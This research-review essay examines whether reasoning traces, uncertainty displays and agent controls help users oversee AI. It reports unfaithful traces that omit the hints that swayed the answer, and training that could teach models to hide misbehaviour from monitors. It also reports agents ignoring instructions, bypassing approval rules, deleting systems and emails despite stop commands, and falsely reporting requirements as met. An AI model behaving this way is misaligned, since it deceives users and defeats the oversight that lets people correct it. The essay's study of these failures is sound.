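*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) breaks faithfulness into three conditions. A reasoning trace is sufficient if knowing it makes the answer easier to predict. It is complete if it captures everything in the request that affected the answer. It is necessary if changing it would change the answer. Suppose someone asks which of two phones to buy and mentions that they love one of the brands. The model reasons about battery life and recommends that brand. Anyone could predict the recommendation from the trace, so it is sufficient. But if the remark about the brand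 decided the recommendation, the trace is incomplete, and the user has received flattery that looks like a technical comparison.

Researchers use planted hints to test whether a model's reasoning trace is complete. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. When the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether the trace mentions the hint. A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

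*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a similar test on 12 models whose weights are public. Across 10,276 switched answers, the traces mentioned the hint in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% by model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double its earlier figure. Young suggests that the increase may reflect more explicit hints, a broader definition of a mention, and changes to the model. A different method of classifying the same traces raised the overall rate to 82.6%. The rate therefore depends heavily on the test, but in every version models often left out something that had changed their answer.

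How often the hint was mentioned in the trace also depended on the kind of hint. The rate was 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, 53.9% when it was a Stanford professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was a statement that the model had given the same answer before. This makes it harder for users to catch sycophancy by reading the trace, because social pressure is among the influences that traces most often omit.

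Still, traces mentioned the hint far more often than final answers did. In a rougher keyword count, Young found references to it in about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. These results provide better evidence for showing users something from the trace than either reader study does.

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports a much lower rate, with eleven models mentioning planted hints in 20.7% of their step-by-step explanations. But this figure includes questions where the hint had no effect, and an explanation can faithfully leave out a hint that didn't matter. Mehta's tests of possible remedies are more useful. Telling the models that researchers were monitoring their reasoning made almost no difference (21.8%). Instructing them to report any hints raised the rate to 100%, but they also reported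 hints in 68.2% of questions that had none, and their accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points. Users are therefore unlikely to get a reliable account of a model's reasoning just by asking for one.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests whether models need the reasoning they write out by removing one step at a time and checking whether the answer changes. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, the answer changed less than 18% of the time on sentiment and arithmetic tasks. For o4-mini, which OpenAI trained specifically to reason, it changed 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work that suggests why: reasoning traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to reach its answer. On easy questions, a model may settle on an answer early and keep generating reasoning that no longer affects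 it.

If so, traces are most informative on hard problems, which are also the ones that ordinary users are least able to follow.

### Why developers show summaries

In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1-preview, an early model that generated a long reasoning trace before answering. OpenAI hid the raw trace from users. Its reasons, quoted in Simon Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, included "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring". The company also didn't want to show users an "unaligned" trace directly, meaning one it had not trained to follow its rules on acceptable content. Willison, who builds software on such models, objected to the decision.

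OpenAI still provides only summaries of its models' reasoning, according to Conklin and North. Anthropic shows Claude's users the model's thinking, but *Beyond Training* (2026) confirms that the company omits it by default for companies building on some of its models. Google lets customers view a model's thinking in Agent Studio, its console for building agents. Conklin and North report that the programming interfaces for three Chinese models (Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3) return the reasoning text itself.

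In 2025 Google replaced the raw reasoning traces of Gemini 2.5 Pro with summaries, and VentureBeat reported a backlash from programmers. One called the change a "massive regression". Another could no longer tell why the model had failed, so had to guess and repeatedly attempt the same repair. Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, replied that the change was "purely cosmetic" and that very few people read the thoughts in the Gemini app. He also accepted that programmers had good uses for raw traces, and said Google could explore restoring them in its tool for programmers.

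Kilpatrick gave no figures, and people might read more if the text were shorter. But raw traces can be very hard to use. Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor of AI at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that DeepSeek-R1 produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" while solving a simple planning problem. He expected most users to find summaries easier to understand, but questioned how well they would reflect what the model had done. The programmers' complaints show that raw traces are valuable to people who know how to diagnose a model, but they are little evidence of whether traces would help other users, such as someone planning a holiday.

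### Whether these reasons justify withholding the trace

Developers have good reason to fear copying. A rival can collect a model's traces and train a smaller, cheaper model to imitate them, which is called distillation. A developer can't easily show raw traces to millions of users without also showing them to rivals, who can open accounts too. Hiding the traces makes copying harder but doesn't remove the risk entirely. Conklin and North cite research on stealing traces even from companies that conceal them.

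The risk that rivals will copy a model's reasoning is a reasonable ground for keeping raw traces from the public, though doing so protects the developer more than the user. It doesn't justify showing users nothing, because a short summary gives a rival much less to copy. It also doesn't justify refusing auditors, who could sign a confidentiality agreement and read the traces on the developer's computers. Conklin and North recommend this kind of controlled access for researchers.

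Unsafe content is a narrower concern. If someone asks how to make a poison, the model might work through dangerous details in its trace before refusing, and the developer has good reason to hide those details from users. But a passage can be embarrassing without being dangerous. If an agent's trace includes a plan to skip a check that the user asked for, hiding that plan would protect the developer's reputation and leave the user worse off. Auditors need to see both kinds of passage because part of their job is to find out how often each occurs.

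The most important argument concerns monitoring, because showing traces to users could make everyone less safe. Developers use automated monitors to read traces for signs of misbehaviour, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* lists this as one of the company's layers of defence. Suppose a developer starts showing raw traces, users complain about rude or alarming passages, and the developer trains the model to produce more pleasant traces. The model may learn to leave out the alarming passages while still doing what they described, so the monitors would lose evidence of misbehaviour. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* describes this risk as one of OpenAI's two main motives for hiding o1's reasoning.

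In this chain of events, the damage begins only when the developer trains the model to change the trace that users see. A developer could display raw traces and promise never to reward or penalise them, but commercial pressure might make that promise hard to keep, and the developer might also break it by accident. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways traces can become less useful for monitoring, including when they leak into the grading of answers. If users read the trace before rating an answer, their opinion of the trace could also influence the rating.

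A separate summary reduces the conflict. The developer can train the model that writes it to be clear and polite without changing the model that reasons, and the monitor still reads the raw trace. This is a good reason to give users summaries instead of raw traces. It is an equally good reason to test the summaries, because a summariser trained to be polite could leave out a sentence like "the user seems to want a yes", which the user most needs to read. Young's results suggest a test in which the developer plants hints, finds the traces that mention them, and counts how many of the summaries keep the mention.

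Hiding traces doesn't guarantee that they stay informative. The paper on reward misspecification also cites evidence that training a model's answers can change its traces, because the same model produces both. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, write that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, had warned that this form of oversight was imperfect and might be fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

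These warnings strengthen the case for letting auditors see raw traces. If a developer says it hides them to keep them useful for monitoring, someone outside the company should be able to check that they still are. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on. The conditions form a chain, ending with whether the monitor catches harmful behaviour, so when several indicators show a problem, the earliest shows where monitoring first failed. Such disclosures would mean little to most users, but an auditor could use them to compare developers or to notice that a new model is harder to monitor than earlier ones.

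Investigators also need access to a model's reasoning after accidents. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that developers should not make AI more capable at the cost of making it harder to scrutinise. They wrote after OpenAI's internal agents gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The same argument applies to smaller losses. If an agent deletes someone's photographs, a log may show which command it ran, and the raw reasoning trace may show whether it misread the request. A developer could keep the trace for a limited time and release it to an independent investigator at the user's request. Rivals would have little to copy, and the developer would be under no pressure to make everyone's traces pleasant to read. The developer would have to tell users how long it kept the trace, since it can repeat private information they typed.

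So the developers' reasons usually justify withholding raw traces from ordinary users, as long as those users get an accurate summary, but none of those reasons justifies withholding the traces from auditors. Programmers who build on a model can make use of the raw traces, but some work for rivals, so a developer might reasonably offer the traces only to customers who agree not to train models on them.

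The evidence gives some support to the first position, that developers must equip users, because traces contain information that answers leave out, and a summary may be the only place where a user can see that a model has misunderstood them. It gives more support to the second position, because readers miss many flaws and the raw text is more useful to monitors and auditors than to the public. It also gives the third position an argument against any law that would require developers to show everyone raw traces. But that position relies on customers' preferences, which looks like a weaker basis because people tended to favour formats that made errors harder to find.

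Conklin and North's team is now running a kind of experiment that neither earlier study included. It compares ordinary chat, chat with raw reasoning, and the team's own workspace, and will measure whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. To settle what developers owe ordinary users, such an experiment would also have to include the summaries that most products show, and tasks in which only the participant knows the right result.

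## Whether warnings and confidence displays help users

The notice telling ChatGPT's users to check important information is about the easiest oversight feature for a developer to provide. It looks the same under a correct answer and an invented one, so it can help only by making people more careful in general. A confidence display is supposed to show users which answers to check.

### General warnings

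Researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for related tasks. According to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, students warned about the summaries were significantly more likely to check them. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked the answers. Some said they already trusted AI with mathematics, and others blamed the time limit, which the researchers had set to imitate a real deadline.

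That warning named a weakness, whereas product notices usually state only that the model can make mistakes. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review 18 studies and conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of these studies, a 2026 trial by Kıyak and colleagues, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice.

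Other experiments have produced mixed results on how much warnings help. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation Acceptance* (2025), 208 Korean adults accepted less false AI-generated information after a warning that AI makes things up. But *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people in which a disclaimer had no effect. A fuller warning lowered participants' trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of the misleading article they then read. Telling them afterwards what was false did reduce it.

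Many users already know what a warning about chatbot errors tells them. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used chatbots at least monthly, and 81% said a chatbot had given them false or inaccurate information in the past 30 days.

A warning can also make people distrust correct answers. Puppart and Aru (2025) gave high school students maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of them incorrect. Students adopted 52.1% of the incorrect suggestions. Reading a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails did not significantly reduce this, but it did lead students to ignore more of the correct suggestions. This would matter more in everyday use, where models are wrong less than half the time. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a warning makes its user reject 25 of the 100 answers at random, the user will on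 average reject 20 correct answers and 5 incorrect ones.

Blanchard and colleagues see more promise in telling people where a system tends to fail. They cite a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of a system's failures helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. The Boston students' work in mathematics suggests that even a specific warning may not help people who are short of time or already trust the model on the subject.

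### What calibration means

A model is well calibrated at 80% confidence if about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with that confidence are correct. If only 60 are correct, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

A model's confidence scores can be well calibrated without helping a user decide which answers to check. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. One reports 70% confidence every time, which is perfectly calibrated but gives the user no reason to check one answer over another. The other reports 96% confidence for half its answers and 44% for the rest. If it is also perfectly calibrated, 28 of its 30 mistakes are in the 44% group, so a user who checks only that group will look at nearly all of them.

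Confidence was easier to display for older AI systems that sorted things into categories, because each label came with one probability. A chatbot's answer about food poisoning may contain a dozen claims, some solid and others doubtful. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025) that researchers still struggle to compute reliable uncertainty for language models.

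### Three ways to estimate a model's uncertainty

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, describe the main methods. One uses the probabilities that a model computes as it generates text. Software can report the logarithm of each token's probability, and a simple formula converts this into a score:

uncertainty = 1 − exp(log probability)

For a log probability of −0.22, exp(−0.22) is about 0.80, so the uncertainty is about 0.20. If a word has several tokens, Villavicencio and colleagues average the tokens' log probabilities before this calculation.

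This method measures a model's doubt about the next word, which can differ from its doubt about the facts. A model that could equally well write "heart attack" or "myocardial infarction" may give each a moderate probability, even though they mean the same thing. It may also give a popular myth a high probability because the myth appeared often in its training text.

Another method is to ask the model for a confidence score between 0 and 100% along with its answer. This takes little extra computation, and the score is easy to read. But the model generates the score the same way as the rest of its text, with no guarantee that it matches the answer's chance of being right. Such scores are often too high, and training on users' approval can make overconfidence worse.

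The remaining method is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. If a chatbot gives five different maximum doses for a medicine, the user should doubt all of them. Repetition takes more computing, and the software has to check whether differently worded answers agree. It also misses consistent mistakes, since a model that has learned the wrong dose may repeat it every time.

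None of these methods can show whether the model answered the question the user meant to ask. For example, a chatbot could give Tuesday's train times with well-founded confidence to a user who is travelling on Wednesday.

### How people respond to uncertainty scores

Villavicencio and colleagues tested three displays on 192 people in the United States, nearly all with a university degree and none working in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of answers the researchers had generated in advance with GPT-4o mini, four of them right and four wrong. Before deciding, participants could open the links in an answer or search Google.

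The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of three displays and 48 to no display. The first was a bar with a single score for the whole answer. The second was a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The third shaded individual words red, with darker shades for greater uncertainty.

| Display | Agreed with the model | Said they relied on the model's answer | Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | Answered correctly |
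|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 67.5% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| One score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 64.7% | 4.09* | 61.7% |
| A score for each reasoning step | 66.9% | 74.3%* | 3.96* | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0%* | 63.5% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

*\* Statistically significant difference from no display*

Shading doubtful words made people agree with the model more often, both when it was right (from about 83% to 89%) and when it was wrong (from about 52% to 57%), so the extra agreement did not make them more accurate. Perhaps people took the unshaded words as approved. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

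Scoring the reasoning steps reduced outside checking. People who saw the scores opened links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people without a display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the scores as a substitute for outside checking. However, people with step scores searched about twice as often when the model was wrong (34%) as when it was right (16%), while people without a display showed no significant difference. The scores may have helped people choose when to search, even though they searched less overall.

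No display significantly changed how many questions people got right. The questions were hard to check, and one participant who reported searching carefully and feeling very confident got only half of them right. The scores were also unreliable, because the researchers chose not to calibrate them explicitly, to resemble what current products might show. The experiment is therefore better evidence against requiring developers to show today's scores than against having them show more reliable ones.

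The study also can't show that the level of detail caused the differences, because the three displays used different formats, and the one that shaded words estimated uncertainty by a different method from the other two. With around a dozen outcomes and three displays, one or two of the significant results could be due to chance.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Their 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam and estimated quantities in images, first alone and then with a model's advice. According to Blanchard and colleagues, each measure reduced overreliance in at least some cases, but the measures generally did not help people rely on the model appropriately. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on it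 badly.

### Doubt expressed in words

A model's answers can also convey uncertainty in ordinary language. Kim and colleagues tested this with medical questions in 2024 and found, according to Villavicencio and colleagues, that people relied less on wrong answers that began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but...". Impersonal statements of uncertainty worked less well. In a study by Park and colleagues, hedged wording also helped readers notice flaws in a model's reasoning.

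A 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues describe, had even more encouraging results. When the researchers matched the wording of a model's explanations to its internal confidence, people became better at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Most warnings and displays have not done this, even when they made people more cautious.

Hedging helps users, though, only if the model hedges when it is likely to be wrong. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted three models from 2024 to answer exam questions in five languages and include a phrase expressing how certain they were. When GPT-4o used strongly confident wording, it was wrong 15% of the time on average, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, was wrong 49% of the time.

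The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions in both English and their other language, along with the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. They relied on strongly confident replies 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese.

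GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, but the same people were more likely to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English. Hedging is common in everyday Japanese, so a reader may take "I think" as politeness. Rathi and colleagues estimated the overall risk by multiplying how often GPT-4o's confident answers were wrong by how often people relied on confident wording, which gave 11.7% for Japanese and 7.5% for English. The estimate is rough because the two rates come from different sets of questions.

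Newer models may be better calibrated, but readers' language habits have probably changed much less. A law that prescribed a phrase because it worked in English could fail in Japanese. Leaving confidence unstated also affects how much people rely on an answer. Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones, and models rarely express confidence unless asked.

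### What users take a confidence label to mean

Before their survey, Warren and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen and Meta interviewed eight chatbot users. All wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what that meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during their interview.

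The team then showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a snake plant, solving a physics problem or taking the blood pressure drug labetalol. Some answers were wrong. The incorrect drug answer, for example, gave a starting dose five times too high. Depending on the group, the answer came with a high or low confidence rating, source icons, source icons plus confident or hesitant wording, or nothing extra. The ratings appeared as a label, a speech bubble or a percentage (85% or 30%).

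Participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Taken literally, 30% confidence means an answer is probably wrong, yet participants on average rated low-confidence answers well above the middle of the scale. They also hardly distinguished right answers (3.78) from wrong ones (3.63). The displays stopped affecting trust once participants learned whether the answer was correct.

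Each person saw only one answer and rated it without having to use it, so the experiment can't show whether a low confidence rating would make someone look up a dose. It does suggest that many people barely adjust their beliefs in response to these ratings, even when they say they want them.

Demand for these ratings varies with the task. In the survey, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice, compared with 42% for role-playing, entertainment or games. Those figures support letting developers vary the display by subject. Most of the people interviewed preferred percentages, but that format received the lowest trust ratings in the experiment. Lower trust might be good if the answer is wrong, so the trust ratings can't show which format works.

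### What a duty should require

Blanchard and colleagues find more reliable effects from features that make answers easier to check. They cite a 2025 experiment by another team led by Kim, in which people relied less on wrong answers when they were given links to sources, while explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. This fits Warren and colleagues' survey, in which people most often checked a chatbot by searching online or reviewing its sources, and rarely by asking how confident it was.

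One person told Warren and colleagues that they probably wouldn't follow a link to a source if they were in a hurry, and another had received links to websites that didn't exist. Interviewees liked designs that showed an excerpt from the source next to the claim. A duty to provide links should therefore require that the page exists and that the user can see the passage supporting the claim. Judging whether the passage supports the claim is harder than checking that the page exists, and a link is little use for advice that isn't based on a published source.

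A duty to calibrate the model would help people who never open a link, and regulators could test it without observing any users. A developer would ask its model thousands of questions with known answers, group the answers by stated confidence, and publish the percentage correct in each group. It should do this separately for each major subject and language, because a good average could hide the Mandarin result. It should also publish how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Otherwise a model that was right 70% of the time could pass by giving every answer a score of 70%, which wouldn't help users decide which answers to trust.

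The case for requiring a particular confidence display is much weaker. Shaded words made users agree more often with wrong answers, and step scores discouraged users from checking answers. A better rule would let developers choose whether to show confidence. Those that do would have to explain what the score means and test whether it helps users tell right answers from wrong ones.

The evidence therefore best supports the second position, because a developer can improve and test calibration without relying on users to notice anything. It also supports the first position on links, and on hedging if the model hedges in the right places. The third position has a good argument against requiring a particular display, but not against requiring developers to measure calibration.

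None of these experiments tested displays of well-calibrated confidence on people using a current model for their own questions. To decide what a duty should include, researchers could randomly assign such users a calibrated score, calibrated wording, links to supporting passages, or none of these, and follow them for several weeks. Blanchard and colleagues found that most studies measure only reliance, so researchers should record separately whether people doubted an answer, whether they checked it, and what they finally did. They could then easily identify a display that raises doubt without leading to better decisions.

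## Whether users can steer and stop AI agents

Suppose a parent asks an agent to buy either annual aquarium passes or day tickets, whichever would cost the family less. The parent can set limits before the agent starts, edit its plan, approve its actions, interrupt it, review the result and undo what it did. Most research on these controls has involved programmers and other employees of technology companies, who probably find them easier to use than the parent would.

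### Setting limits

The parent could type "don't spend more than $300" into the request, or give the agent a card with a $300 limit. The card is safer because the bank enforces the limit even if the agent ignores the typed rule.

Users often complain that AI agents ignore their instructions. For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect. In 13.0% of the 6,623 cases they found, the agent had ignored an explicit instruction. These figures can't show how often agents fail, because people choose what to post and many of these posts came from programming forums.

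The researchers also asked 73 experienced users how they would respond to such failures. Rewriting the instructions was the most common lasting change, at 36%. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions, which is usually safer. Those who had experienced one may have found that restrictions got in the way of their work.

Technical limits can fail too, especially when an agent borrows a person's access. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated permissions while fixing a bug in December 2025 and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. The agent deleted and recreated the system, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a digital key that was meant for managing web domains but also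 allowed deletion. Users can't set sensible limits if the product doesn't show what each permission allows.

Many users also leave the settings alone. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 programmers who used agents at work. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. One programmer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, but another used the default mode and had "not messed around with the configurations too much". If professionals keep the defaults, the parent probably will too, so the limits a developer switches on by default matter more than the number of settings it offers.

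### Editing the plan

The agent might plan to compare prices for two visits a year. If it shows the parent this plan before starting work, the parent can change it to four visits.

People seem to engage with plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. The difference doesn't prove that users are catching mistakes, since plans may need changing more often. But a plan is easier to judge than a single command because it shows what the command is for.

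Deciding how much detail to give an agent is difficult. Passi and Singh watched a team in a computational biology laboratory argue about this while testing agents. A brief request left the agent to choose the method, and a very detailed one risked doing the agent's reasoning for it. For an ordinary user, writing out every detail could take longer than doing the task.

A plan also can't settle choices that arise later. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates websites. Users can edit its plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company gave it several tasks at once, including comparing annual passes with day tickets to the Seattle Aquarium for a family of four.

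Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task gave a wrong answer. The most common problem, which affected six participants, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time. Users can't correct such an assumption in the plan if the agent makes it only after reaching the ticket page.

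Agents may also depart from a plan after the user approves it. Such departures made up 11.5% of the complaints that Mittal and colleagues found. Yet several programmers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done, and checked it instead of the work. Developers could reduce the risk that users miss a departure by marking each one, and some of Magentic-UI's users asked for a clearer view of how a revised plan differed from the original.

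### Approving actions

A request to confirm a $260 payment to the aquarium gives the parent a clear decision to make. But a programmer using an agent may face dozens or hundreds of requests a day, mostly for harmless commands. Approval fatigue sets in when people see so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues' explanation is that routine decisions encourage fast, automatic thinking, and people don't easily switch to slow, deliberate thinking when a dangerous request appears in the middle of a task.

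Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's August 2026 announcement. These rates are weak evidence of inattention by themselves, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

An experiment that Anthropic commissioned provides better evidence. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks with the agent. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

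Even people who had seen few requests approved most of the dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. Cutting the number of requests might therefore not be enough to make users read them.

The testers may have been less careful than usual because their own files weren't at risk in the test environment. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing these requests with an automated check. Still, the gap is probably too large for these problems to explain all of it.

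Many users turn off some or all permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change or delete files. Anthropic's earlier study of experienced users found a similar shift, with users approving fewer actions one by one but interrupting the agent more often.

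### Letting software approve actions

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a setting in which software decides whether Claude Code may take each action (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August, and in October announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. When the software blocks a risky action, Claude looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking for approval.

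In the experiment with paid testers, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers rejected only six that the check allowed. Using both would have stopped 943, so human approval added almost nothing to the check on these commands.

The check did slightly worse on real cases. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude went beyond what Anthropic's employees wanted, while blocking only 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

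This pattern fits the best argument for equipping users, which is that only they know what they wanted. Almost any user would have wanted to stop the dangerous commands in the experiment. A check can be trained to recognise such commands, but it can't determine whether the parent wanted passes that include guests unless the parent has said so.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions themselves, compared with 2.4% of those with automated approval. However, users chose their own settings, and people who approve actions by hand may do riskier work. The comparison also relied on another model to judge how harmful each action was. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

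For the aquarium purchase, a sensible arrangement would let software approve page visits and block suspicious payments, and ask the parent only about the final purchase. The request should list the passes, the total and any assumption that affects the price. It is still uncertain whether people would read a rare request carefully, given how many dangerous commands the testers approved early on.

### Interrupting the agent

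To stop the agent from buying the wrong passes, the parent has to be watching, notice the mistake in time and have a control that works.

The programmers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work, and most never looked at the agents' reasoning unprompted. They relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Most had broken their work into small tasks, which made monitoring less necessary. Someone who hands an agent an afternoon's shopping has more reason to monitor it, but probably less patience for doing so.

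Redirecting an agent is also harder than stopping it. One programmer found that an agent given a correction "doesn't get back on track", so they would stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Some of Magentic-UI's users wanted to return to the step that had gone wrong, change it and continue from there. Some also wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for permission, instead of just accepting or refusing.

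Users sometimes cannot stop an agent even when they try. In one case that Wang and colleagues collected, a director of AI alignment at Meta saw an OpenClaw agent start deleting her Gmail inbox. She sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but the agent continued until she reached her computer and ended the program. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. She was an expert who noticed and understood the problem, but she had no stop control that worked from her phone.

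A stop button should therefore cut off the agent's access to files and accounts without waiting for the model to respond. Developers could test this without recruiting users by pressing the button at random moments in thousands of trial runs, from a phone as well as a computer, and counting the actions the agent completes afterwards. A regulator could set a limit on that number much more easily than define "effective oversight".

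Users also need options between letting the agent continue and shutting it down. The parent might want to pause all purchases while the agent keeps comparing prices. Agents that keep running without making progress were the most common complaint in the Reddit posts, at 15.4%. Limits on time and spending could stop these agents even when nobody is watching.

### Reviewing the result

After the agent finishes, the parent could check the aquarium's prices directly or read the record of what the agent did. These records can be far too long. Passi and Singh describe a 7,230-word log for a trivia question about two cities. But a parent who checks only the answer can miss a mistake in how the agent reached it.

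In the biology laboratory, for example, researchers asked an agent to analyse videos of fruit flies and compare how fast they moved with a small light on and off. The agent used one fly's data to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the result fell within the range the researchers had decided to accept. They found the error only by examining the agent's steps.

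This mistake was invisible in the result, like the silent defects in code that passed its automatic checks. It would matter most when someone used the agent again, because the next fly might be unusual. The parent would run the same risk by trusting the agent to plan every family outing after it guessed a child's ticket price correctly once.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to make records easier to check. In their second study, 12 people judged Magentic-UI's answers using a flowchart of its steps, a written summary with links to screenshots, or a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They recognised about 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the checklist. Each design was tested with different questions, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked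 reasonable.

In the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with links to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers using the original record and four using the redesigned one. Half the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Original record | Redesigned record | Effect size, g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people correctly found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
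| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence when people missed an error (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size, Hedges' g, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The redesign seems to have helped people find errors faster, but the confidence interval includes zero, so it may have had no effect. Across all the answers, the redesign saved only about 12 seconds.

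People made two more correct judgements out of 48 with the redesigned record. The study's averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either record, so neither extra correct judgement came from catching an error. But they were more confident about the wrong answers they accepted when they used the redesigned record, possibly because it showed a green tick beside each requirement the agent reported meeting, even if the report was false.

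These results come from only 12 people, so they can't establish whether the design works. But they do show why a developer should also measure how many errors users catch, because the redesign would have looked like a success if judged only by how quickly users finished and how confident they felt.

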